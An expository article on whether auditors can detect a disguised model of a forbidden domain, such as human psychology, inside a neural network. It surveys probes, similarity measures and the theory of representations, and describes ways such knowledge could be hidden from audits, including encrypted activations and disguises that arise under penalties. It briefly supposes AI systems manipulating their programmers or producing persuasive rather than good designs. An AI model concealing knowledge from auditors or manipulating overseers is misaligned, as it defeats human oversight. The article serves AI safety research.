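# How to tell whether a neural network contains a disguised version of a forbidden model

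## Why forbidding a domain creates a detection problem

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. The rules it has learned are hard to read out of the trained network, and a research field called interpretability is devoted to trying. This difficulty matters for safety proposals that would forbid an AI system from modelling some subject, called the *prohibited domain*. In most versions the subject is human psychology, and in others it is dangerous biology. A *forbidden model* is a structure inside the network that represents the prohibited domain well enough to predict it or act on it.

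Such a ban is hard to check because training favours any internal structure that gives good answers, and nothing in training makes that structure look like a model. A network may end up with a *functional equivalent*, a structure that does the forbidden model's job whatever its form. An auditor who inspects the network finds long lists of numbers whether or not it contains one.

### The behaviorist genie

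In *Epistemic exclusion*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) used that term for a restriction that keeps an AI from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or confines it to a class of models that predict less well than those it could otherwise use. His leading example is the behaviorist genie. A genie is an AI that carries out tasks for its owners, and a behaviorist one may model bridges, proteins and computer chips in any detail but may model minds only with a permitted class of simple models. The name recalls B. F. Skinner's school of psychology, which described what people do without describing their inner lives.

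One reason to forbid an AI from modeling people is that it could use a detailed model of its programmers to manipulate them. Another is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, a worry the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime". An AI that understood matter and technology extremely well but hardly understood people might avoid both dangers and still do very important work.

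The design needs a class of human models that is clearly safe, and a reliable way to detect every time the AI is modelling a human, including when it models anything humans partly affect. This covers many ordinary tasks. An AI that forecasts electricity demand, for example, is also forecasting when people get up and cook dinner. One variant of the genie has human monitors approve each new subject before the AI may model it. This works only while nothing bypasses the list of approved subjects, and it becomes unworkable if the AI opens a new human-related subject every second and somebody has to check each one.

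### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more practical work on AI that doesn't use human models. By a human model they meant, broadly, anything a system learns about people's preferences or thinking from what people say, choose or approve of.

The main example is a very capable AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it on data from an invented city, then on data from some odder ones. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting metrics and arguments. The developers must then decide whether to trust the AI with the real city.

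Kumar and Garrabrant answer that it depends on whether the system models humans. If it models transit but not people's judgement, its easiest way to produce a design that looks good is to produce one that is good. If it also models what people find convincing, it can instead produce a design that persuades them without being good. The developers cannot easily tell which it did, because they have only their own judgement to check with, and that is no longer an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the people checking it. They compare this to an exam, where a mark is good evidence of what a student has learned unless the student drilled past papers, in which case a higher mark is less informative.

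They concede that a system without human models still has this problem to some degree, because developers who reject bad-looking designs, debug the system and try again are also selecting for designs that fool them. This selection is weaker than selection inside the system's own search because it happens only once per round of debugging.

Bugs are another argument for forbidding a domain. If a programming error makes a system pursue the opposite of its objective, and the objective concerns abstract puzzles, the result is probably useless. If the objective concerns what people like and dislike, the result could be horrible, because the system would pursue what people dislike. OpenAI saw a small example of this when a bug flipped the sign of the reward for a language model that was learning from human ratings. The model still wrote fluent text, but all of it was sexually explicit content of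 the kind that raters had been told to rate lowest.

The argument about manipulation matters most here, but it is also the most loosely stated. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", but it is unclear what "close" means. A police analyst who fits a simple regression to predict which cases detectives will solve has modelled human behaviour, yet the regression is nowhere near able to manipulate the detectives.

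Garrabrant later gave a version of the argument that handles this better. In it, closeness means how similar two systems look to an overseer. To an overseer inspecting a system's internals, modelling people in order to help them looks similar to modelling people in order to trick them, and he saw little hope of telling the two apart in a very capable system. Reasoning about physics should look different from either, so the better rule to enforce is a ban on modelling people at all. He thought that perhaps twenty years of serious effort would let researchers distinguish superhuman thought about physics from thought about humans. In this version, the ban is useful because a breach is easier to detect than a breach of a subtler rule, so the argument loses most of its force if nobody can detect a breach.

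### What the ban costs

The plainest objection, which Kumar and Garrabrant raise themselves, is that a system ignorant of people is not much use to them. Even if a system can prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, somebody still has to turn that into a better future, and to specify each task so exactly that the system doesn't need any sense of what they had in mind. A system's usefulness depends heavily on how well it understands what its users want, and a good understanding of what people want is already a model of people.

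Oversight makes this trade-off worse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind who doubted the programme, discussed this problem with Garrabrant, and they largely agreed about how it arises. Feedback on results can be nearly free of information about humans, since whether a simulated bridge stands doesn't depend on who is watching. Feedback on *how* the system reached its results contains a good deal of information about how people reason and which steps they consider sensible, and a system that learns from it will pick that up. But watching the reasoning is among the better ways to catch a system going wrong. Shah preferred to keep the oversight and accept the human models, because he thought a plan with very little human modelling was much less likely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted people to work on both approaches, because he thought they carried different kinds of risk and was satisfied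 with neither.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was sceptical of the behaviorist genie. He would have been shocked if developers gave up so much capability for safety. He also doubted that the ban made the problem much easier. In his view, if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with the control.

That last point is a strong objection to using a ban on human models as the main safeguard. It is a weaker objection to a ban that serves as one precaution among several, and it barely applies to a ban on pathogen biology, because some users could do harm with that knowledge however well the AI behaves. Developers of language models already attempt narrower bans like this. They filter texts on hazardous subjects out of the training data, or they use *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove knowledge a model has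 already acquired.

### How a forbidden model gets in anyway

Choosing a task and training data that seem unrelated to a forbidden domain may make a forbidden model less likely, but it may not rule one out. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from text and video made by people. Language models learn from such text. But Kumar and Garrabrant also described *implicit human models*, which arise because even tasks that seem independent of people contain a little information about the people behind them. For example, a transit system exists to carry people, so it is hard to state the design problem without revealing something about them. A collection of abstract puzzles contains information about whoever designed the puzzles.

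Yudkowsky had already described what a learning system might do with such leaks. In his example, an AI must predict the whole world as well as it can, except for one basement, which it must not model. The basement affects things outside it, such as the household's electricity bill. Yudkowsky expected that many naive versions of the ban would lead the AI to build something that was not technically a model of the basement but "played the same role", because the AI would need it to predict everything else well.

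His mathematical example is a superb mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime. The mathematician must not notice that the digits add up to 9, because any number whose digits add up to 9 is divisible by 9. Nor can anyone ask for the product of 3 and 100 + 10 + 1, which is 333. Forbidding one fact therefore means forbidding or disabling every way of reaching it.

Yudkowsky added that a practical ban does not have to be perfect. The AI need not predict everything else as well as possible, and some of the prohibited domain may leak in without doing harm. This makes the ban more feasible but, if anything, makes the auditor's job more delicate, because the auditor must judge how much leaked in and whether it is enough to use.

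Penalising the forbidden knowledge more heavily may not help either. If a task rewards some knowledge of people, and developers penalise every form of that knowledge they can recognise, the knowledge that survives will tend to be in forms they cannot recognise. Proposals to train an AI purely on science and mathematics have the same problem because they depend on transparency tools, which someone has to supply, to confirm that the system's reasoning never leaves its permitted subjects.

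### What an auditor looks at

A typical network is a stack of *layers*, and each layer is a row of *units*. A unit multiplies each number from the layer below by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The numbers that the units produce for a given input are their *activations*. A layer of fifty units therefore turns each input into a list of fifty numbers, or a point in fifty-dimensional space, and a thousand inputs give a thousand points. The pattern of these points is the layer's *representation* of those inputs, and nearly every test an auditor can run uses it.

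To interpret activations, an auditor applies a map, which is a rule that turns one list of numbers into another. In a *linear* map, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, perhaps with a constant added. Such a map can rotate, stretch or flatten the cloud of points. A *non-linear* map can also multiply inputs together, bend the cloud or cut it up. The choice between them affects what a test can find.

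For example, a transit-planning network might propose a timetable from two inputs, *a* and *b*. Input *a* is 1 when line A is delayed and 0 otherwise, and *b* is defined the same way for line B. The network's developers have forbidden it to model riders' behaviour, and the forbidden variable *p* is "riders switch lines". Riders switch when exactly one line is delayed, because they have no reason to switch if both lines are on time and no better line to switch to if both are late.

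| Line A delayed (*a*) | Line B delayed (*b*) | Riders switch lines (*p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both inputs are about trains. But *p* is useful to the network, because riders who switch will crowd the line still running, and a timetable that accounts for them will work better.

No linear map can determine *p* from the two inputs. Suppose one could, so that the score *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* was positive exactly when riders switch. With no delays, the score is *c*, so *c* ≤ 0. With one line delayed, the score must be positive, so *w*₁ + *c* > 0 and *w*₂ + *c* > 0. Adding these gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*c* > 0, so *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* > −*c* ≥ 0. But *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *c* is the score when both lines are delayed, which should not be positive. The non-linear map *a* + *b* − 2*ab* equals *p* in all four cases.

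The example also shows that a network can contain information about the prohibited domain without containing a forbidden model. The inputs *a* and *b* completely determine *p*, so the information is present before the network computes anything. If that were enough to break the ban, every network that receives delay reports would break it. A network contains a forbidden model only if it has computed *p* in some form and can use the result.

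An auditor can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* occurs when a test reports a model of riders in a network that merely lengthens the timetable of each late line separately and never computes whether riders switch. A *miss* occurs when the network does compute *p* but spreads it over many units in an unfamiliar code, and the test fails to detect it. A false alarm may lead the developers to discard a good network. A miss is worse for the purposes of the ban, because the forbidden model goes into use certified as compliant.

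### What there is to compare the network with

Every test compares the suspect network with something, and what the auditor has to hand decides which tests are possible.

The auditor may have a *reference network*, one known to contain the forbidden model. For the transit planner, this could be a second network trained openly to predict when riders switch. Three of the main tests usually compare the audited network with a reference network. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distances between inputs in each network's representation and correlates the two sets of distances. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two representations arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of the other through a simple connecting layer and checks whether the combination still works. But somebody has to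 build and keep the reference network, which for pathogen biology means keeping a model that the ban was meant to eliminate.

Sometimes the auditor instead has a written description of the forbidden algorithm, such as "compute *p* from *a* and *b*, then choose the timetable according to *p*". Causal abstraction needs a description that specifies the variables and how each affects the next, because it replaces parts of the network's internal state and checks whether the output changes as the description predicts. RSA can also use a description, because the auditor can write one of its two tables by hand, with distance 0 between days that share a value of *p* and 1 between days that do not. The description is quick to write for the toy, but nobody has one nearly complete enough for human psychology, so an auditor would have to test for some small piece of it.

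Often the auditor will have neither a written description nor a reference network, only examples from the domain, such as a few hundred days of delay reports with a note of whether riders switched. These are enough to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts *p* from the suspect network's activations. The notes are essential because a probe has to learn from right answers. An auditor with a written description can produce those answers by computing *p* for each day, but one with a reference network can do so only if somebody already knows how to extract *p* from it.

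## How one function can take many internal forms

Comparing a suspect network with a reference network is informative only if two networks that do the same job look alike inside, and often they do not. The job determines the inputs and outputs, but the computation between them can vary a good deal. How much it can vary depends on what "the same job" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

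### Four meanings of "functionally equivalent"

The easiest sense of "same" to check is *same outputs*, where two networks give the same answer to every input in the domain. A ban cannot use this definition, because two networks can both contain a model of riders even if their outputs have nothing in common. For example, the auditor's reference network might predict whether riders will switch lines, while the transit planner produces a timetable.

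Layers in two networks carry the *same information* if anything you could work out from one layer, you could also work out from the other. This definition is too broad, because it would count every planner that receives the delay reports as equivalent to a model of riders.

*Same algorithm*, meaning the same steps in the same order, is too narrow a criterion for the ban. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Sun and Toneva then generated 100 variants of each, and all 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time. Similarly, the transit planner could add up the delays and check whether the total is exactly one, or it could compare the two lines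 and check whether they differ. Both are models of riders, but a ban on one algorithm would allow the other. It is also unclear when two algorithms are the same, because that depends on how finely one describes the steps.

That leaves *same causal role*. A structure has the causal role of *p* if its value differs between days when riders switch and days when they do not, and if changing it changes the timetable as though the riders had behaved differently. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar working test, calling any pattern of activity a representation if one can reliably decode the expected content from it and altering it alters behaviour in the expected way. A ban needs this meaning because it applies whatever the structure's form and excludes information that the network has received but never used.

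A network might compute *p* in a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero. The unit doesn't affect today's timetable, but a little further training could connect it. A careful ban would cover this unit too, so an auditor has to consider what the network could easily use as well as what it does use. *Use and usability* (2026), a joint attempt by researchers from several fields to clarify the concept of representation, is organised around the same two ideas.

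### Four codes for one variable

Suppose the planner adds an extra train exactly when riders switch, so its output equals *p*. The table gives four hidden layers that could produce this output.

| Day | *p* | Code 1: *p* | Code 2: only A delayed, only B delayed | Code 3: *a*, *b* | Code 4: *p*, 10*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delays | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A delayed | 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 10 |
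| Only B delayed | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Both delayed | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 10 |

Code 1, the one most people would picture, is a single unit that is 1 on days when riders switch. No linear map of *a* and *b* picks out those days, so a network whose units replace negative numbers with zero cannot compute Code 1 directly from the inputs. The layer below must use some other code.

That other code could be Code 2. One unit computes *a* − *b* and replaces a negative result with zero, and the other does the same with *b* − *a*. Neither unit equals *p*, but their sum does, so the next layer only has to add them. In Code 2, the two days on which riders switch are √2 apart, further than the distance of 1 between either of them and the day with no delays.

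Ordinary training finds Code 2, but it finds other codes just as readily. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, trained 1,000 networks with two hidden units on this same function, each from different random starting weights. The 296 that trained successfully fell into six types. In one type, with 83 networks, the hidden layer was Code 2 apart from its scale. In the most common type, with 88, one unit responded when both lines were delayed, the other responded when neither was, and the output was high when both units were inactive. No map of any kind can turn one of these layers into the other, because each gives the same activations to two inputs that the other distinguishes. Code 2 does this for the no-delay day and the both-delayed day, and the most common type does it for the two single-delay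 days.

Code 3 is a copy of the inputs, and the next layer computes *p*. The copy does not by itself contain the forbidden model, because a planner that lengthens the timetable of each late line separately, without modelling riders, could have exactly the same layer. The two planners differ in the weights that act on this layer. The forbidden model is therefore in the step between this layer and the next, and an auditor who looked only at the layer's activations would have to reach the same verdict on both planners.

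Codes 2 and 3 also differ in only one row of the table. If the auditor's sample contained no day on which both lines were late, the codes would be identical on that sample, and the auditor would mistake a copy of the raw inputs for a model of riders.

Code 4 has one unit equal to *p* and another equal to 10*a*, which the next layer ignores. If the four kinds of day are equally common, *p* has a variance of 0.25 and 10*a* has a variance of 25, so *p* accounts for about 1% of the layer's total. A test based on the distances between days will therefore mostly measure whether line A is late. Trained networks often have a milder version of this imbalance, because simple features tend to take up more of the variance than complicated ones, as Lampinen and colleagues describe.

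### How much freedom the weights leave

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) measured this freedom in a network simple enough to solve completely, with two layers of weights and no non-linear step. The weights *W*₁ turn an input *x* into hidden activations *h* = *W*₁*x*, and the weights *W*₂ turn those into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. If we replace *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹, where *Q* is any invertible matrix (a linear map that can be undone), the output becomes *W*₂*Q*⁻¹*QW*₁*x*. *Q*⁻¹ and *Q* cancel, so the output is unchanged, but the hidden activations are now *Qh*.

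The last step of the toy planner is linear, so the same trick works there. Code 2 has activations (*h*₁, *h*₂) and outputs *h*₁ + *h*₂. One choice of *Q* gives the activations (*h*₁ + *h*₂, *h*₂), so the first unit is now *p* itself. Another gives (*h*₁ + 50*h*₂, *h*₂), in which few people would recognise *p*, although the next layer can still recover it with the weights 1 and −49.

Braun and colleagues divided the networks with the lowest possible training error into four types. In the table, the "size" of a set of numbers is the sum of their squares.

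| Type of solution | What it minimises besides training error | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | Size of the overall map *W*₂*W*₁ | Almost arbitrary |
| Minimum representation-norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of *W*₂ | Unique up to rotation and reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm | Size of *W*₁ plus size of *W*₂ | Unique up to rotation and reflection |

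"Almost arbitrary" is meant literally. For a task that required placing items in a hierarchy of categories, Braun and colleagues chose a general linear solution in which the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant, and the outputs were still optimal. In a non-linear network that recognises handwritten digits, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted label of any training image. They had to construct these elephants deliberately, so the demonstrations show what is possible but give little evidence about what training usually produces.

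In the two minimum-norm types, the training data alone determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer, and items that are close in the hierarchy get similar activations. Braun and colleagues call these representations *task-specific* and the free ones *task-agnostic*. The two task-specific types still differ, because one reflects only the hierarchy and the other also reflects the statistics of the inputs. An auditor who compared them would therefore find an imperfect match, even though the two networks compute the same function.

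This freedom can also make a working test fail. Braun and colleagues let a network's weights drift randomly among solutions with identical outputs, and a linear decoder trained on the starting representation soon stopped working. An auditor's probe could fail in the same way after the network is trained further. Braun and colleagues also measured how well linear regression could predict one network's hidden layer from another's, a common method for comparing networks with brains. The result depended more on which types of solution they compared than on whether the two networks computed the same function.

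### Which pressures make hidden layers alike

Independently trained networks often develop similar representations, so some pressure must be making them similar. In the linear network, neither the need to generalise to new data nor the need to cope with noisy inputs makes representations similar, although both are obvious reasons to expect orderly ones.

Error on new data depends only on the network's outputs, and so only on the product *W*₂*W*₁. Any *Q* cancels out of that product, so two networks can generalise equally well with completely different hidden layers. Noise *ξ* added to the input reaches the output as *W*₂*W*₁*ξ*, and the error it is expected to add grows with the size of *W*₂*W*₁. Robustness to input noise therefore favours least-squares solutions, which can still have completely different hidden layers.

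Noise in the weights themselves is different. The hidden activations multiply any error in *W*₂, so large activations make it worse. *W*₂ multiplies any error in *W*₁, so large outgoing weights make that worse. With the noise suitably scaled, the expected extra loss is proportional to

‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖² + a constant,

where *X* contains all the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of squares. The first two terms are exactly what a minimum representation-norm solution minimises, and *Q* does not cancel out of them. Suppose a single hidden unit has activation *h* and outgoing weight *w*, and the output *hw* must equal 1. With *h* = *w* = 1 the sum of squares is 2. With *h* = 10 and *w* = 0.1 the output is the same, but the sum is 100.01.

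Code 4 would do badly under this kind of noise. Its unit 10*a* has an outgoing weight of zero. If that weight drifts to 0.1, the output rises by 1 whenever line A is late, which is enough to add an unneeded train.

Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes networks towards low-norm solutions, which may be one reason representations often agree. But Braun and colleagues describe this as a bias of some training methods that is not guaranteed to operate in a given network.

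Theiss and colleagues extended the analysis to non-linear networks with one hidden layer. They found that a broad class of weight changes that preserve the function affect the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. Given enough spare units, these changes can bring the correlation between the network's table of similarities and a reference network's as close to 1 or −1 as one likes without changing the output. For 100 test inputs, fewer than 5,000 extra units suffice, provided each input contains enough numbers. This makes the correlation almost meaningless as a test for a forbidden model, since it could be close to 1 for a network without one and close to −1 for a network with one.

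Choosing the smallest weights removes this freedom under fairly mild conditions, but only among networks that compute the same function on every input. Code 2 and the alternative that uses "both delayed" and "neither delayed" give the same outputs on the four days in the table but different outputs on inputs in between. Their weights are equally small, so we cannot choose between them by preferring small weights.

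Networks whose outputs are only nearly the same can also differ inside. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied the final representation in a family of models that includes language models and image classifiers. If two such models give identical probabilities and their representations use all the available dimensions, an invertible linear map relates the representations. But Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models' probabilities can be arbitrarily close, by a standard measure of difference, even when no linear map relates their representations. They also found large differences between the representations of some image classifiers that performed similarly well. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations, which is mildly encouraging for an auditor of large models.

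### What a match with a reference network proves

Since a layer can contain information in a form that is hard to extract, it helps to measure only the information that a chosen set of maps can extract, called *usable information*. If the four kinds of day are equally common, Code 3 contains one bit of information about *p*, because it determines which of two equally likely values *p* has. Linear maps can extract none of that information, because the best linear prediction of *p* from *a* and *b* is no better than chance. In Codes 1, 2 and 4, linear maps can extract the whole bit.

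*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) uses this idea to connect two kinds of similarity. Two layers are *functionally similar* for a task if neither adds usable information about the task to what the other provides. They are *representationally similar* if the permitted maps can reconstruct each layer completely from the other. The paper proves that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity but not necessary. Codes 1 and 2 show why it is not necessary. Both determine *p*, but Code 1 does not record which line is late, so Code 2 cannot be reconstructed from it.

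The proof requires that the input completely determine both each layer's activations and the right answer to the task. Real riders would break the second condition because they do not all behave the same way on the same kind of day, but a fixed rule for predicting them would satisfy it. The proof also requires that applying one permitted map after another give a permitted map, as it does with linear maps.

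In experiments with 58 vision models and 12,459 pairs of layers, pairs with representational similarity close to 1 were almost certain to be functionally similar, but pairs with low representational similarity often had high functional similarity too. All the models were trained on labelled images, and none were transformers, the type of network behind language models.

An auditor should therefore give more weight to a match than to a mismatch. A near-perfect match suggests that the suspect layer contains what the reference layer contains, but a poor match doesn't rule this out. The guarantee applies only to a perfect match, and a score close to 1 can mislead. For example, a linear map from Code 4 can perfectly predict a layer that contains only 10*a*. A linear map from that layer can predict all of Code 4 except *p*, which is 1% of the variance. Almudévar and Ortega's score takes the worse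 of the two directions, so it gives these layers a similarity of 0.99, although the second layer contains no information about *p*.

Functional similarity in this sense means that two layers contain the same information, while the ban concerns whether that information plays the same causal role. Even if the layers match perfectly, the network may not use the information.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

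Lampinen and colleagues use *homomorphic encryption*, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme example of the separation between function and visible form. Each step produces an encrypted result that, when decrypted, matches what the ordinary calculation would have produced at that step.

A simplified version of one such scheme can compute *p*. Its key is a secret odd number, say 101. The scheme encrypts a 0 or a 1 by adding a small random even number and a random multiple of the key. If *a* is 1, it might become 1 + 6 + 707 = 714, and if *b* is 0, it might become 0 + 4 + 1212 = 1216. The scheme decrypts a number by dividing it by the key and checking the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0.

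Adding the two encrypted numbers gives 1930, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 101. The remainder is odd, so the answer is 1, and riders switch. If line B had been late as well, *b* might have become 1217, making the sum 1931 and the remainder 12, so the answer would be 0. The system has computed *p* just by adding two numbers, without needing the key. Real schemes use far longer keys and also allow multiplication, which makes much more complicated calculations possible.

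If a network worked this way, an auditor who had only its activations would have no practical way to find *p*. A transit planner would be easier to audit because somebody has to be able to read its timetable, so some part of the network must decrypt the result. An auditor who has all the weights therefore has the key too, though they would still have to find it. The encryption would hide the model completely only if the network passed its encrypted results to somebody outside who held the key.

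Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that such computational demands may help push learning systems towards simpler formats. Ordinary training also doesn't obviously favour encrypted activations. It might if developers penalised every forbidden model they could recognise, but disguises that need much less computation, such as Code 4's oversized neighbour, would probably appear first.

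### The case for convergence

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues that good solutions to hard tasks should look alike. Yamins had earlier proposed with the philosopher Rosa Cao that the harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, and so the more any two solutions will resemble each other. The paper proves a version of this informal principle.

One theorem concerns two networks whose layers are related by linear maps both before and after a non-linear step. A unit that replaces negative numbers with zero has a kink, a sudden change of slope, where its input crosses zero. An invertible linear map cannot remove a kink, so each kink in one network must line up with a kink in the other for the layers to stay related after the non-linear step. The individual units must therefore match, apart from their order and scale.

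Another theorem works backwards from the output. If two networks differ at an earlier layer, the non-linear steps after it will generally carry the difference forward to the outputs. Matching outputs therefore force the layer below to match, then the layer below that, and so on. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

The theorems rest on several assumptions. The two networks must solve the same task and match, at least up to a linear map, at their last layer. Their layers must be minimal, meaning they contain no redundant units. The task's inputs must drive each unit across its kink, and the next layer must use the result. The task must also be hard enough to force a layer to use many of its units. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires only 60, the theorems guarantee a match for only 60. The weights must lie outside an exceptional set so thin that weights chosen at random would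 almost never land in it. Finally, the version for approximate matches requires that differences in one layer do not shrink to almost nothing in the next.

Yamins and Nayebi say that minimality and the effects of training on the exceptional set need more study. They suspect that real networks use a moderate or large share of their units, and cite image networks trained from different random starts, whose layers are nearly linear maps of each other just before each non-linear step. Their results mostly apply to transformers, except in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Linear maps can relate two residual streams, but their individual units need not match.

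The theorems require the two networks to share a task, and a forbidden model would probably not meet that requirement. The reference network predicts when riders switch, while the planner produces timetables, so the theorems do not apply to the pair. The forbidden model is only one component of the planner, and components can differ even between networks trained for the same overall purpose. Sun and Toneva compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must supply the recipient's name. Earlier work had found that the two families use different internal mechanisms for this task. On Sun and Toneva's own similarity measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the averages were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them.

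Minimality is the most disputed assumption. Theiss and colleagues object that networks usually grow as their tasks get harder, so the number of possible solutions need not shrink. Yamins and Nayebi accept that redundant units can dominate a raw comparison, and they propose removing them and comparing what remains. The two papers disagree more about how close real networks come to being minimal than about the mathematics. The assumption is harder to rely on when a developer penalises recognisable forbidden models, because redundant units can easily change how a layer looks without changing what it does.

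The principle's requirement that the task be hard is more encouraging. The toy's *p* is easy to compute, and training produces several unrelated codes for it. A detailed model of human psychology would be far harder to build, so it should have fewer possible forms if the principle holds for components as well as whole networks. The forbidden models that most deserve a ban might then vary least from network to network.

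The theory would be most useful to an auditor who has two planners trained on the same task from different random starting weights. If someone has already found the model of riders in one planner, and the theory's assumptions hold, a linear map between corresponding layers should show where to look for it in the other.

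## Reading out forbidden information, and what removal experiments show

Probing is probably the first test most auditors would run, because it needs only the suspect network and some labelled examples.

### Training a probe

For the transit planner, the auditor starts with a few hundred days of delay reports and a note for each day of whether riders switched lines. They run the planner on each report and save the activations *h* of one layer. They set aside perhaps a fifth of the days and fit the probe on the rest. For a linear probe, this means choosing weights *w* and a constant *c* so that the average of

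(*w*·*h* + *c* − *p*)²

is as small as possible, where *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the activations. Then they run the probe on the days they set aside and compare its predictions with the notes.

One common score is *R*², the share of the variance in *p* that the predictions account for. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always predicting the average. For yes-or-no variables, researchers often use AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen "yes" case a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

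If the layer uses Code 2, the weights (1, 1) and the constant 0 give *h*₁ + *h*₂ = *p*, so *R*² is 1. If the layer uses Code 3, the copy of the raw inputs, a linear probe fails completely when the four kinds of day are equally common. Riders switch on half of the days when line A is late and on half of the days when it is on time, so *a* has zero covariance with *p*. The same holds for *b*. Least squares therefore sets both weights to 0 and the constant to ½, and *R*² is 0. If the auditor gives the probe the product *ab* as a third input, the weights become 1, 1 and −2, and *R*² rises to 1.

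The zero depends heavily on which days are in the sample. Suppose each line is late on one day in ten, independently of the other. Both lines are then late on one day in a hundred, and *p* nearly equals *a* + *b*. The same linear probe on the same raw inputs now explains 78% of the variance in *p*. An auditor might well take that as evidence that the network models riders, although the network has not computed anything yet. So it is worth running every probe on the raw inputs too, and counting only the improvement over that score as evidence about the network.

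### How strong a probe should be

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor should allow the product term. Some object that a probe that can multiply may do the computation itself. On Code 3, the probe with the product term has used reports about trains to compute when riders switch, so the model of riders may exist only in the probe. Others answer that a linear probe will miss anything the network stores in a non-linear form, and that training does not guarantee a linear form.

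Code 3 is consistent with either conclusion, since a planner can have this layer whether or not it models riders. The stronger probe falsely flags the planner that doesn't model riders, and the linear probe misses the one that does. The days that the auditor set aside don't help much either, because there are only four kinds of day and the probe's training data already includes all of them.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on strong probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They were studying whether a language network represents grammar. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The tags were unrelated to anything the network had learned, so the probe could predict them only by memorising them. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's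 score on the grammar task minus its score on the random tags.

In the toy example, a control task gives each of the four kinds of day a random yes or no. A probe that uses *a*, *b* and *ab* can fit any labelling, so it gets 100% on both *p* and the control task, and its selectivity is zero. A linear probe on Code 1 also gets 100% on *p*. But Code 1 has the same activation for the day with no delays and the day with two, and the same activation for the two single-delay days. The probe therefore averages 75% on random labels, so its selectivity is 25 percentage points.

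Elena Voita and Ivan Titov took a different approach in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). Suppose someone must send 100 days of notes to a colleague who already has the activations. If the sender ignores the activations, each yes or no takes one bit, for a total of 100 bits. Alternatively, the two can train identical probes on the notes sent so far. If the probe already predicts the next note with confidence, sending it takes far less than one bit. The total number of bits, called the description length, depends on both how quickly the probe learns and how accurate it becomes.

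A probe that only memorizes needs one bit for each new pattern of activations. It needs 2 bits for Code 1, which has two patterns, and 4 bits for Code 3, which has four. The gap is small because the example is small. With 20 lines, and riders who switch when an odd number of lines are late, Code 1 would still need 2 bits. The raw delay reports would have about a million possible patterns, so 100 days would almost never repeat one, and the probe would need close to the full 100 bits. Given enough labelled days, the probe would reach perfect accuracy in both cases, so accuracy alone can hide the difference.

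Both methods make false alarms less likely, because they measure how much of the computation the probe did itself. They don't help with misses, because Code 3 has the same selectivity and description length whether or not the layers above it compute *p*.

To avoid misses, it makes more sense to choose the probe's strength based on the rest of the network. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that if a probe with more capacity than a network's final step finds nothing in the last hidden layer, the final step has nothing to use. The same reasoning should apply to earlier layers if the probe is at least as capable as all the later layers combined. That condition is hard to meet in a large network, and a probe trained on a few hundred examples may fail to find a code that it could in principle read.

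An auditor can reasonably use both kinds of probe at every layer. In the guilty planner, *p* becomes linearly readable as soon as a layer above Code 3 computes Code 2, whereas in the innocent planner it never does if the auditor's sample is balanced. A strong probe is more useful for ruling things out, and its positive results need a control. The same dispute recurs over the alignment maps in causal abstraction.

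### Information that is present but unused

Even a perfect probe score shows only that a layer contains the information. In Code 4, the next layer does not use one of the units, yet a linear probe can read from that unit, without error, whether line A is late.

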